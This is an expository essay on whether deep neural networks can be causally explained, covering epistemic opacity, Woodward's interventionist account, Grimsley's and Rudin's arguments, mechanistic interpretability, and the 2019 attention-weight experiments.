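# Causal explanation of deep learning systems and the justified use of black-box AI

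## Deep networks, causal explanation and the meaning of black box

A deep neural network is a computer model that passes its input through many layers of simple units. Numerical weights connect the units, and a training program adjusts those weights until the outputs fit many examples. Such networks classify X-ray images, score loan applications and produce text, often with high accuracy. They are also hard to understand, and people commonly call them black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output.

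A hospital that wants to predict which patients will get worse, or a lender that wants to predict who will default, can use an interpretable model instead of a deep network. The builders of an interpretable model restrict its form, for example to a short list of rules or a points table, so that people can follow how it reaches each output. The choice between the two raises three questions: whether anyone can give a causal explanation of what a deep network does in terms that people can follow, how much accuracy a user gives up by taking the interpretable model, and when someone may act on the output of a model that nobody can explain. The answers constrain each other only loosely. A deep network might be explicable in principle but still unexplained when a doctor needs it, and a lender who loses no accuracy with the interpretable model has little reason to wait for an explanation of the network.

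### A network small enough to read

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. Each input, x1 and x2, is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The units compute:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

The expression max(0, …) means that a unit passes on its sum when the sum is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. With both inputs on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output y is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The four possible inputs give these values:

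| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called "exclusive or". It is also easy to describe how the network computes this. The unit h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is positive only when both are, in which case the output unit subtracts the 2 that h1 contributed.

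The hidden units are necessary. As Jurafsky and Martin recount, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute this function. To see why, suppose a unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are off, so b is at most 0. It must output 1 for either input alone, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both above 0. Adding these shows that w1 + w2 + 2b is above 0, and since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b is also above 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are on, but the function requires 0.

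This network contains nine numbers, six weights and three constants, two of which happen to be zero. A large modern network contains billions. Each step is still easy to understand, a sum followed by a simple function, but the network as a whole no longer has an easy description. The textbook stipulates its weights, whereas training sets the weights of a real network, so there is no designer's plan to consult. Nobody can tabulate the inputs either, because a hundred on/off inputs already allow more than 10^30 combinations, and an image has far more than a hundred pixels. The hidden units also come without descriptions like "counts the inputs that are on". Someone has to find such descriptions, and short ones may not exist. The network's owner can therefore print out every weight and still have no description like the one given for h1 and h2.

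### Secrecy and complexity

Philosophers call this predicament "epistemic opacity", a term Paul Humphreys introduced in discussing computer simulations. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace the idea to his observation in 2004 that most steps between the start and end of many simulations cannot be inspected directly. Humphreys later defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge (quoted in Müller, 2025, *Deep opacity in AI*). Opacity in this sense depends on both the person and the time. A loan model may be opaque to the applicant but clear to the bank, and a network that is opaque to everybody this year may not be in ten years.

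Müller distinguishes three degrees of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank could find out how its system reached a refusal but the applicant cannot. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when no effort by the experts could remove it. Evidence that engineers do not understand a network today establishes standard opacity, but showing that the opacity is deep requires a further argument.

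The causes of opacity matter as much as its degree, because they call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the people affected lack the technical training to understand them, or the learning method and its scale make them too complex to follow. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses a lack of training, but neither does much about the third cause. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) likewise distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are merely proprietary. Its example of a proprietary function is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The formula is a trade secret, but experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests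 that people could follow it if a court ordered its release. Disclosing a network's billions of weights would not make the network understandable. The dispute over causal explanation concerns this problem of complexity, not secrecy.

Creel's 2020 work, as summarised by Doboszewski and Elder, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm functions as a whole, how programmers have realised it in code, and how the program ran on a given occasion, with what hardware and data. Even with full access, the engineers who run a large network can have the code and a log of the run but usually don't know how the trained network functions as a whole.

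Doboszewski and Elder argue that opaque methods can still earn trust where independent checks are available. Their position is close to computational reliabilism, the view that a system's results deserve trust because its process yields correct results most of the time.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One response to complexity is to use a simpler model. Rudin gives a model with three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. A computer found these rules in data from Florida, but a defendant can check them by hand against his own record. Not every interpretable model is this simple. Rudin holds that interpretability means different things in different fields and comes in degrees,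 from models whose variables people can understand together to models with a light constraint, such as that the output can only rise as a certain input rises.

The other response keeps the black box and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. Often this account is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin's objection concerns fidelity, or how closely the imitation matches what the black box computes. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and the user may not know in which cases. If it always agreed because it computed the same thing, the user could use it in place of the black box.

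Agreement on outputs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an imitation can match many of a model's predictions while using different inputs. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions, and someone might report that the model flagged a man because he was black, although race was never an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS.

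Rudin goes further and writes that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. That seems too strong. It holds for a simpler model meant to match the black box on every input, but a statement about a model can be true and still incomplete. In one of her own examples, a lender tells an applicant that he would have qualified with $1000 less debt. That may be exactly right about the black box, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin also objects to relying on such statements for other reasons, including that the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person.

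Both responses yield accounts of a model, which can be correct without explaining anything about the world the model predicts. Rudin cites a case from radiology in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine. "The output changed because of the word 'portable'" could be a good causal explanation of what the network did, but it would not explain why a patient was ill. It would still be very useful to a hospital about to buy the network, which is one reason to want explanations of models.

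### Causes as things one could change

What makes an explanation causal is itself a philosophical question, and the answer that matters most for the dispute over networks is the philosopher James Woodward's "interventionist" account. It belongs to a family of theories that treat causes as handles for manipulating effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, set the account out for computer scientists. The account centres on counterfactual dependence, which is how an outcome would differ if some factor were different. An explanation has to let people answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Saying only that a loan was refused and that the applicant had debts therefore does not explain the refusal, but saying what would have happened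 with smaller debts begins to explain it.

To test whether an outcome depends on a variable, an experimenter has to change the variable in a way that affects the outcome only through that variable. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water it gets. A gardener who delivers extra water with a high-pressure hose and damages the plant has not tested the effect of the water.

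In the small network, when both inputs are on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0. Switching x1 off to find out what h2 contributes raises the output to 1, but it also lowers h1 from 2 to 1, so the result mixes a loss of 1 through h1 with a gain of 2 through h2. A surgical intervention holds h1 at 2 and forces h2 to 0, which gives an output of 2. In large networks, researchers attempt this with methods such as interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Grimsley and colleagues deny that interventions on the language networks they examine can be surgical.

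The last ingredient is invariance. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it stays true when circumstances change in certain relevant ways. Unlike lawhood, invariance comes in degrees, and an invariant generalisation can have exceptions. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" is invariant as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. It fails when both inputs are 0.5, because h1 is then 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1 although neither input is fully on. A better generalisation, which still holds in this case, is that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rising until the sum reaches 1 and falling after that.

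### Shallow and deep explanations of one refusal

Hitchcock and Woodward use invariance to say why some explanations are deeper than others. On their account, an explanation is deeper if it still holds under more changes to the object being studied, whereas an older idea measured depth by how many different objects an explanation covers. A formula that adds up the effects of water and fertiliser on a plant's height gives a shallow explanation of that height. A theory of plant physiology would be deeper, since it would presumably still hold under conditions where the formula failed. Explanatory depth in this sense is the range of what-if questions that people can answer correctly with the explanation, and it is unrelated to the number of layers in a deep network.

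A hypothetical lender's model approves a loan only if the applicant's monthly debt repayments are at most 40% of monthly income, or 50% if the applicant has held the same job for five years. An applicant earns $3,000 a month, repays $1,300 and has been in her job for two years. Her limit is $1,200, so the lender refuses her.

A shallow explanation is that her repayments were $1,300 and that she would have got the loan if they had been $1,200 or less. This is true, and it is causal by Woodward's standard, since changing the repayments alone would have changed the outcome. But it covers only changes in repayments, with everything else held fixed. If her income drops to $2,800, the limit drops to $1,120, and she would be refused again even after cutting her repayments to $1,200.

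The deep explanation gives both percentages and the condition about the job. From it she can work out that either an income of $3,300, which would raise the limit to $1,320, or three more years with her employer would have been enough. Income and time in the job, which were unstated background conditions in the shallow explanation, are now variables. Hitchcock and Woodward consider this perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies fails on Mars, but Newton's laws still hold there because they include the planet's mass and radius.

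They say an explanation may also be better because it gives more accurate values, holds over a wider range, or depends less on how someone brings a change about. A plant that gets its whole season's water on the last day will not grow tall, so "total water" is too coarse a variable. A lender's model might have the same feature. If it also used the total sum owed, an applicant who cleared a debt and one who spread it over more years could get different results despite having the same monthly figure.

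Hitchcock and Woodward also rule out generalisations that are right only at scattered points, which they compare to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day. They require an explanation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. This matters for post hoc explanations because an account that matches a network on a set of test cases could still fail for inputs in between.

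Imbert (2013) argues that the depth criterion can reward adding irrelevant facts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, grants that under interventionism, high-level features count as causes just as readily as fine physical detail, so a debt ratio can be a cause as much as a weight inside a network can. But she doubts that early versions of the account, including Hitchcock and Woodward's, can show that a high-level explanation is better. This worry is practical for deep networks, because a computer with the complete list of weights can answer every what-if question about the output. That list would be hard to improve on by depth alone, yet it would not help a loan applicant understand the decision. An explanation of a network therefore has to be deep enough for the question and short enough for a person to use, and it is not obvious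 that one explanation can always be both.

Even the deep explanation does not justify the refusal. Müller observes that a person who asks why a bank turned down her credit card application wants a justification as well as a cause. Knowing that the 40% limit caused the refusal does not show her that 40% is a fair limit, or that the lender should have let a model apply it.

Philosophical arguments, experiments inside networks and mathematical theorems bear on whether people can explain deep networks causally. Comparisons of models on the same data show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, but not whether anyone could explain the black box. Judging whether someone may use an unexplained model requires both kinds of evidence, as well as experiments with the people who rely on its output, the record of systems already in use, and what the law and ordinary fairness require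 a lender or hospital to tell the people it makes decisions about.

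## The philosophical argument against deep causal explanation

Christopher Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that deep networks are too complex for anyone to explain causally. He takes his standard of causal explanation from Woodward, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A causal explanation of an output has to give a pattern of counterfactual dependence.
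2. To find such a pattern, someone has to intervene surgically on the network's variables.
3. The units of a deep network are so numerous and interconnected that nobody can intervene surgically on one of them, because its value "cannot be disentangled from the values of each other node".
4. So nobody can find a pattern of counterfactual dependence in a deep network, and causal explanations of it fail.
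5. People still need explanations of systems that decide on loans, parole and diagnoses, so they should look for non-causal ones.

Woodward's theory requires explanations to answer what-if questions, and these are the questions a refused loan applicant wants answered. Rejecting the theory would therefore be an unsatisfying response to the argument. The claim that surgical intervention is impossible is much less secure.

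### Intervening on a program

A network is a program, so a programmer can stop it halfway, overwrite the value of any unit and let it run on. If the network passes values forward through its layers, the earlier units keep their values, which were already computed before the change, and the later units change only as a result of it. This seems to be exactly what Woodward requires in the definition Grimsley quotes, which says that any change in the effect must come through the change in the cause "and not via some other route".

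The paper that Grimsley wrote with Mayfield and Bursten in the same year suggests why he thinks otherwise. It includes a diagram in which a variable D affects a variable H only through other variables. Grimsley and his colleagues say that this link resists surgical intervention, because changing D while holding all the variables in between fixed would not change H. They are right that H would not change, but Woodward's definition does not require holding fixed the variables through which D acts on H.

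Suppose the small "exclusive or" network had one more unit, z = max(0, 3 − y). With both inputs on, h2 is 1, y is 0 and z is 3. Forcing h2 to 0 raises y to 2 and lowers z to 1, so z depends on h2. Holding y at 0 during the test would keep z at 3 and wrongly suggest that h2 makes no difference, because h2 affects z only through y. Similarly, a test that held a plant's roots and leaves fixed could never show that water makes the plant grow, since water acts through them.

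Interactions between units pose a real difficulty. In the small network, turning x2 on raises the output by 1 if x1 is off and lowers it by 1 if x1 is on. A result that holds for one setting of the other units may therefore fail for another, and the number of settings grows very quickly. In a network of 1,000 units, an experimenter can switch off one unit in 1,000 ways, two in 499,500 ways and three in more than 166 million ways. Nobody could run every combination on a large network or remember the results. Each intervention would still be surgical, but interaction threatens invariance because a statement about what one unit does may hold only under narrow conditions. A full account therefore needs a great many such statements.

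Grimsley first writes that surgical intervention on a particular node is "likely to be impossible", but by the end of the paragraph he describes it as impossible.

### The claim about attention layers

The joint paper makes a narrower claim about attention layers, which many language networks use to give each input word a weight. Researchers had been reading a high weight as a sign that the word mattered to the output. If a network rated a film review as negative and put a high weight on "waste", that looked like an explanation. Other researchers then scrambled or deleted attention weights and often got the same output. Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention is not explanation, but they think those experiments fail to show it, because an attention layer takes its input from the rest of the network, which the experimenters did not hold fixed. They argue that no such manipulation is surgical,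 so attention weights cannot supply causal explanations at all.

This reasoning has the same weakness as the general argument. When an experimenter changes only the attention weights of a trained network, the earlier layers still compute the same thing. The reasoning also contradicts Grimsley's own paper, in which he grants that the experimenters showed that surgical intervention on attention is possible and says the obstacle lies in the rest of the network.

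A manipulation that leaves the output unchanged is also informative. If a review's score stays the same when someone changes the attention weights, the score did not depend on those weights over the range tested. That answers a what-if question, and it is hard to see how anyone could use the answer against attention as an explanation while denying that such questions can be answered.

A more modest but useful claim still holds. A high weight on a word is not by itself evidence that the output depends on that word, so someone has to test whether it does.

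### No explanation, or none short enough

Grimsley also gives a shorter argument for his conclusion, which depends on how he defines "interpretable". He first calls an algorithm interpretable if a complete account of the relationships between its steps exists. By that definition, any network whose code and weights are on file is interpretable. Later he writes that to call a system non-interpretable is to say that nobody can establish a pattern of counterfactual dependence for it, and that the failure of causal explanation "follows directly from the definition". It does follow from this second definition, but calling deep networks non-interpretable in this sense assumes that nobody can establish such a pattern for them, which is the point in dispute.

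In support, he argues that no human could parse a full list of nodes and weights. This is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his. He also moves from the claim that a system's workings are unknown to the claim that nobody could establish them. In Müller's terms, this is a step from standard to deep opacity, and it needs a separate argument.

Apart from any randomness its builders add on purpose, a trained network is a fixed function. Every intervention on it has a definite result, so the pattern of counterfactual dependence exists, and a computer can calculate any part of it. But there may be no description of the pattern short enough for a person to use. Grimsley and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that explanation becomes impossible when a causal chain has more variables than the person receiving the explanation can track.

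Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. This limit has to apply to the variables in an explanation rather than the parts of the thing being explained, or hardly anything would have a causal explanation. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet people explain its pressure by its temperature and volume. Counting a network's units therefore does not settle whether a few coarse variables could explain its behaviour.

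There are reasons to doubt that they would. Nothing in training requires a network to develop a counterpart of temperature. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes Boge's earlier remark that weights and activations are "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content", unlike the terms of an ordinary scientific model. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) quotes a related point from Creel, that a map of a program's parts does not help much when the parts are tiny, simple and numerous. But both remarks concern single units and weights, so they do not rule out meaningful variables made up of many units.

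*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an online forum post, questions whether deep learning systems are harder to interpret than ordinary models. A node in a hand-built causal model may be labelled "tree", but the label doesn't affect how the model works, and checking that the node tracks trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. This seems right for large models whose variables stand for things someone has to recognise, but less so for a points table in which a clerk enters the applicant's age.

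### Explanations that are not causal

Having given up on causal explanation, Grimsley considers three replacements, and to his credit he endorses none of them without reservation.

One is a non-causal version of the counterfactual theory. Alexander Reutlinger has proposed widening the theory so that an outcome can depend on something that does not cause it. Grimsley says that such a version might escape the objections to causal accounts if it applied to deep networks, but he does not settle whether it does. One reason for pessimism is that a non-causal counterfactual explanation still consists of a pattern of dependence, which could still be too large for people to follow.

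Mathematical explanation is another candidate. The standard example is the old city of Königsberg, where nobody could cross all seven bridges in one walk without repeating one. Such a walk is possible only if at most two of the city's land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. This explains every failed attempt without mentioning what any walker did. The approach looks promising for neural networks because they are mathematical objects, but Grimsley doubts that their mathematics connects to the world as clearly. It is obvious how the graph of Königsberg represents the city. Someone who asks how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas is asking partly about the fruit, and it is not clear how the network's mathematics represents the fruit.

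Mathematical explanations do work for some questions about networks. The proof that a single unit cannot compute "exclusive or" explains why every attempt to train one to do so fails, whatever the data and starting weights. But this proof explains what a whole class of networks cannot do, and an applicant who wants to know why a particular network refused her loan needs a different kind of explanation.

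Grimsley's remaining candidate is explanation by models. Scientists often explain a phenomenon by building a model of it, and training a deep network produces a model. But this model is what needs explaining, and Grimsley does not see how a model could explain itself. It might explain the network that produced it, but the model makes the decisions, so it would still need to be explained.

Grimsley and colleagues add a few more options from the philosophy of physics, such as "minimal-model" explanations, which show why the differences between many systems do not matter to some behaviour they share. They also concede that most theories of explanation, including the non-causal ones, require an explanation that people can break into separate statements or causes they can grasp, which a non-interpretable network does not allow. If so, the obstacle is again the shortage of graspable variables,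 which has little to do with causation and affects the proposed replacements as much as causal explanation. Grimsley concludes that the fault lies with existing accounts of explanation. One could as well conclude that no account of explanation, causal or otherwise, will supply those variables, and that researchers have to look for them in the networks.

### Whether explanations of black boxes must be false

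Some explanations of a network's behaviour are false. Grimsley describes work by Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, who recorded people playing the video game Frogger and paused occasionally to ask why they had just made a move. They used the answers to train one network to generate comments on the moves of another that played the game. The comments sounded sensible but did not describe what happened inside the playing network. Grimsley calls them rationalisations. At best they show how a move could have come about, but someone affected by a high-stakes decision needs to know how it actually came about.

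Approximations are a harder case because they are partly right. In her fidelity argument, Rudin claims that they must be wrong somewhere. This argument resembles Grimsley's in one respect. If someone found a short and fully faithful description of a network, Rudin would say that the network had been interpretable all along. Her conclusion therefore holds for any network that remains a black box, but it does not show that any particular network must remain one.

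Rudin also gives an example of a different problem, which is that an explanation can be true and still be nearly useless. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. For a picture of a dog, she shows that the map for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly mark the part of the image the network uses, but neither shows what the network does with it.

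Andrés Páez reaches a conclusion like Rudin's from the philosophy of explanation. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he starts from the common view that explanation is "factive", meaning that an explanation's statements must be true. He thinks nobody can meet this condition for many machine learning models, because the simple models used in their place are not strictly true of the originals. He proposes aiming for understanding instead of explanation, and accepting aids to understanding that are not literally true.

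Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), uses a similar idea to defend post hoc explanations. Scientists understand a great deal through idealised models they know to be false, such as those that treat gas molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. A simplified account of a network could give understanding in the same way. Claus Beisbart sets a similar standard in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). He requires an explanation to be correct but rules out only those that are wrong in every respect.

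Fleisher's reply is convincing within limits, because whether an idealisation is harmless depends on who uses it and for what. "The model refuses anyone who repays more than 40% of income" is false of the hypothetical lender's model, which allowed 50% after five years in the same job. The statement does no harm to the applicant with two years in her job, because the exception would not apply to her for another three years. It would mislead an applicant with six years in her job who repays 45% and gives up on a loan she could have had. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressures. The user of a post hoc explanation often does not know where it fails, which was Rudin's worry about explanations that agree with the model 90% of the time. The comparison with science therefore holds only for explanations that include some account of their limits.

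Søgaard, whom Schuster and Boge quote, treats the choice of an explanation as a minimisation problem. In symbols, one looks for the explanation E of a model M that minimises

d(E, M) + λ × s(E)

where d is how far E departs from the model, s is the size of E, and λ is the weight that the user puts on brevity. If λ is 0, the best explanation is the model itself. As λ grows, the best explanation gets shorter and less faithful. Schuster and Boge think the right balance depends on the purpose: an engineer who is debugging a model needs more fidelity than a person deciding whether to trust one prediction. They also point out that researchers usually have no independent standard against which to check an explanation. Agreement on outputs is easy to measure, but agreement with the process inside is not, so the quantity d may itself be in doubt.

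### Philosophers who think networks are explicable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable, however complex they are. According to the summary in Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), they consider four standard accounts of explanation, based on laws, statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms, and find that on each account, added complexity does not change the features that make something an explanation. On the account based on laws, for example, an explanation deduces what happened from a law and the particular circumstances. For a network, the weights serve as the law, the input supplies the circumstances, and the output is what is deduced. The deduction is equally valid whether it takes a few lines, as for the "exclusive or" network, or billions of steps, as for a large one.

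Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's configuration is a law, which is reasonable because the configuration describes only one network and stops being true when somebody retrains it. Woodward's account avoids this objection because it requires only a generalisation that stays true under some range of changes. Prasetya objects that the survey omits the "unificationist" account, on which an explanation must bring many phenomena under a few patterns of argument, and that networks are not explainable on that account. Erasmus and Brunet reply that the dispute is over their "indefeasibility thesis", the claim that added complexity does not make a thing less explainable.

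Erasmus and colleagues seem to be right to reject the claim that no explanation exists. But a deduction with billions of steps is no use to a loan applicant, and Grimsley could agree with them on that. Their disagreement is largely about whether to call something an explanation if nobody can understand it.

According to Rabiza, Stefan Buijsman also starts from Woodward in his 2022 work on explanatory depth, and he recommends abstract variables because they make an explanation more general and easier for people to hold in mind. On this view, replacing weights with something like a debt ratio does more than accommodate human limits, because the abstract variable can extend the explanation to cases that a description of a few weights on one occasion would miss. A complete list of weights would still answer more questions, which remains a difficulty for this view, but people could not use that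 list without a computer.

Rabiza proposes explaining networks as biologists and neuroscientists explain organisms, by describing mechanisms. A mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities produce some behaviour. The investigator first specifies the behaviour to be explained, then breaks it into simpler operations and the system into candidate parts (decomposition). The investigator next matches each operation with the part that performs it (localisation) and reassembles the pieces in a model to see whether they reproduce the behaviour (recomposition). Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise recommend that researchers borrow coordinated discovery strategies from the life sciences, because existing methods fail to show how a trained system works as a whole.

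Rabiza replies to Creel that the parts can be circuits or patterns of activation across many neurons, and need not be single neurons. As an example, he cites researchers at OpenAI who identified a circuit that detects curves and rebuilt it by hand in a blank network. This also answers Grimsley, because Rabiza is claiming that researchers have found variables of the right size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, so whether an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, the standard of correctness that Schuster and Boge find missing exists inside the network, though researchers might still have trouble reading it.

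Some philosophers would deny that a network is a mechanism, because its "neurons" are entries in tables of numbers and a full mechanistic explanation is supposed to include the physical parts. Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the hardware on purpose. This seems enough for most uses; for example, a hospital that wants to know why its network reacted to the word "portable" does not need to know which chip did the multiplication.

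The objections about scale are more serious, and Rabiza accepts much of their force. Kostić argues that a mechanistic explanation of a large network is unachievable in practice because it would require detailed knowledge of too many interacting parts. Some systems may hardly decompose, since what each part does depends heavily on the others. Rabiza allows that small, local mechanisms may be the best anyone can hope for, as in neuroscience. He adds that some parts may match no human concept, so researchers could locate them and measure their effects but have no word for what they do. Sarkar, a computer scientist, suspects that explanation may never catch up with the growth of models, but he finds this less worrying than it sounds because people can make good use of models and explanations even when both are incorrect.

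The mechanistic position shows what it would take to find an explanation of a network that is short enough for people to understand, though it does not show that every network has one. It treats whether such an explanation exists as a question for experiments, an approach Grimsley's argument would have ruled out in advance.

### Whether a network explains the world

Scientists also use deep networks to study things like weather and disease. Someone could understand a network well and learn little about the weather from it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that a scientist can even learn a good deal about the weather from a network without understanding it.

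According to Beisbart, Sullivan holds that a model's opacity does little to prevent people from using it to understand phenomena. She sees the obstacle as "link uncertainty", which she defines as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to its target. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from electronic health records. She holds that the better the evidence that the model's inputs and outputs connect to real disease in the way assumed in the model, the more a researcher can learn from it, even if nobody can follow how it gets from inputs to outputs.

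Räz and Beisbart reply that Sullivan does not consider explanations of how a phenomenon actually came about. A doctor who uses Deep Patient may learn which features of a record go with which diseases, and so better grasp how things in the domain are connected, which philosophers call "objectual" understanding. She does not learn from this why her patient is ill. Evidence that the network tracks correlations accurately would reduce the link uncertainty, but the correlations would still not be an explanation.

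Beisbart's 2025 paper works this out for what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist has trained a network, knows how to run it and gets a prediction. His example is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather over the whole globe. They used almost no scientific knowledge about weather, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. For the scientist to understand why the predicted weather occurs, Beisbart requires that:

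- she has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information
- the explanation is correct, at least in its central respects
- she accepts it
- she can use it to draw further conclusions, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different conditions
- she is justified in accepting it

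Her first difficulty is the requirement to have an explanation. The network's prediction amounts to an argument: temperature and pressure had certain values this morning; later values depend on them in the way the network's function specifies; so tonight's values will be such and such. But the statement about the function is not a known law, and it does not describe a cause or a mechanism. In a conventional simulation, the programmers put in the equations that govern moving fluids, so they know the argument contains a law. The network's function might also break down into such laws, but someone who has only trained and run the network cannot tell. She can believe that it contains a correct explanation, as one can trust that a friend knows where the party is without knowing oneself, but that belief gives her nothing to reason with.

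She could answer what-if questions by running the network on altered inputs. Beisbart responds that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, whereas the question was about the person. This may be too strict, since scientists do most of their reasoning with instruments of some kind. He objects more convincingly that the answers would not rest on any explanation she could state.

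In one case, Lemos and colleagues did find a law, Newton's law of gravitation, inside a network they had trained on the orbits of the planets. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, along with a structure whose connections represented forces between pairs of bodies.

He is more optimistic about running a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on monthly temperatures and the factors that warm or cool the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming when they included the human contribution, but not when they left it out. This gave them evidence that human activity is a partial cause of the warming, without having to understand the model's inner workings. But they had to know that the data included the other relevant causes,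 because otherwise the apparent effect of the human contribution might have been due to something that rises along with it. The model also didn't show how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

Sullivan and her critics therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Researchers can learn from an opaque model which factors matter, provided they already know a good deal about the subject, but they usually cannot learn why a particular event happened. Beisbart is more persuasive on this second point. He attributes the limitation mainly to opacity, which prevents anyone from telling whether the model contains an explanation at all.

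In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* (2023), Buijsman agrees with Räz and Beisbart about ordinary predictive models but looks to networks built specifically to find causes. Drownings and ice cream sales rise together because hot weather increases both, and a model that only predicts may use one to predict the other. A method built to find causes tries to recover the diagram of what causes what. Kalainathan and colleagues, for example, trained networks to generate artificial data according to different candidate diagrams, then trained another network to judge which data looked most like the real data.

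The method did better than many that use no networks, but its results were unreliable. In one test it found a true causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35, and it included one false arrow in 95 runs. Buijsman regards interventions in the world as the only sure way to identify causes, and he attributes such errors to their absence. A researcher who studies the network itself has an advantage because she can change any part of it and run it again.

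## Experiments that change a network from inside

Researchers can test a claim about how an internal value of a network matters by overwriting the value partway through a run and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace much of this work on language networks to a 2019 dispute about attention weights. The dispute included the experiments that Grimsley and colleagues dismissed as not surgical.

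### The attention dispute of 2019

Most of the networks in this dispute worked in roughly the same way. A recurrent layer processed a text in both directions and turned each word into a list of numbers. The network then averaged these lists, using attention weights that added up to 1, and the last layer computed a label from the average. Researchers who read the weights as explanations often displayed them as a heat map over the text.

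Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on networks that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, recognised diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answered questions about a passage or judged whether one sentence followed from another. They first compared the attention weights with another measure of a word's importance, how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word. They compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for recurrent networks, depending on the dataset, and between 0.48 and 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately.

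This difference suggests that the trouble comes from how a recurrent network represents words. The numbers attached to each word carry information from the whole text, so a high weight at "waste" also gives weight to information from other words.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one experiment they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the typical change in the output. In another they searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). They measured the distance between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, and for many texts they found adversarial weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum.

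In one example, a negative film review scored 0.01, where 0 is fully negative, and the network put much of its weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by 0.006, and a set of weights that emphasised "was" also gave 0.01. Diabetes was an exception, as changing the weights changed the output a lot when a summary contained evidence of the disease, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

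These results count against the explanation that the review scored 0.01 because of how the weights were distributed. They don't show that the word "waste" was unimportant, because nobody removed it from the review, and its influence could have reached the output through the numbers attached to other words.

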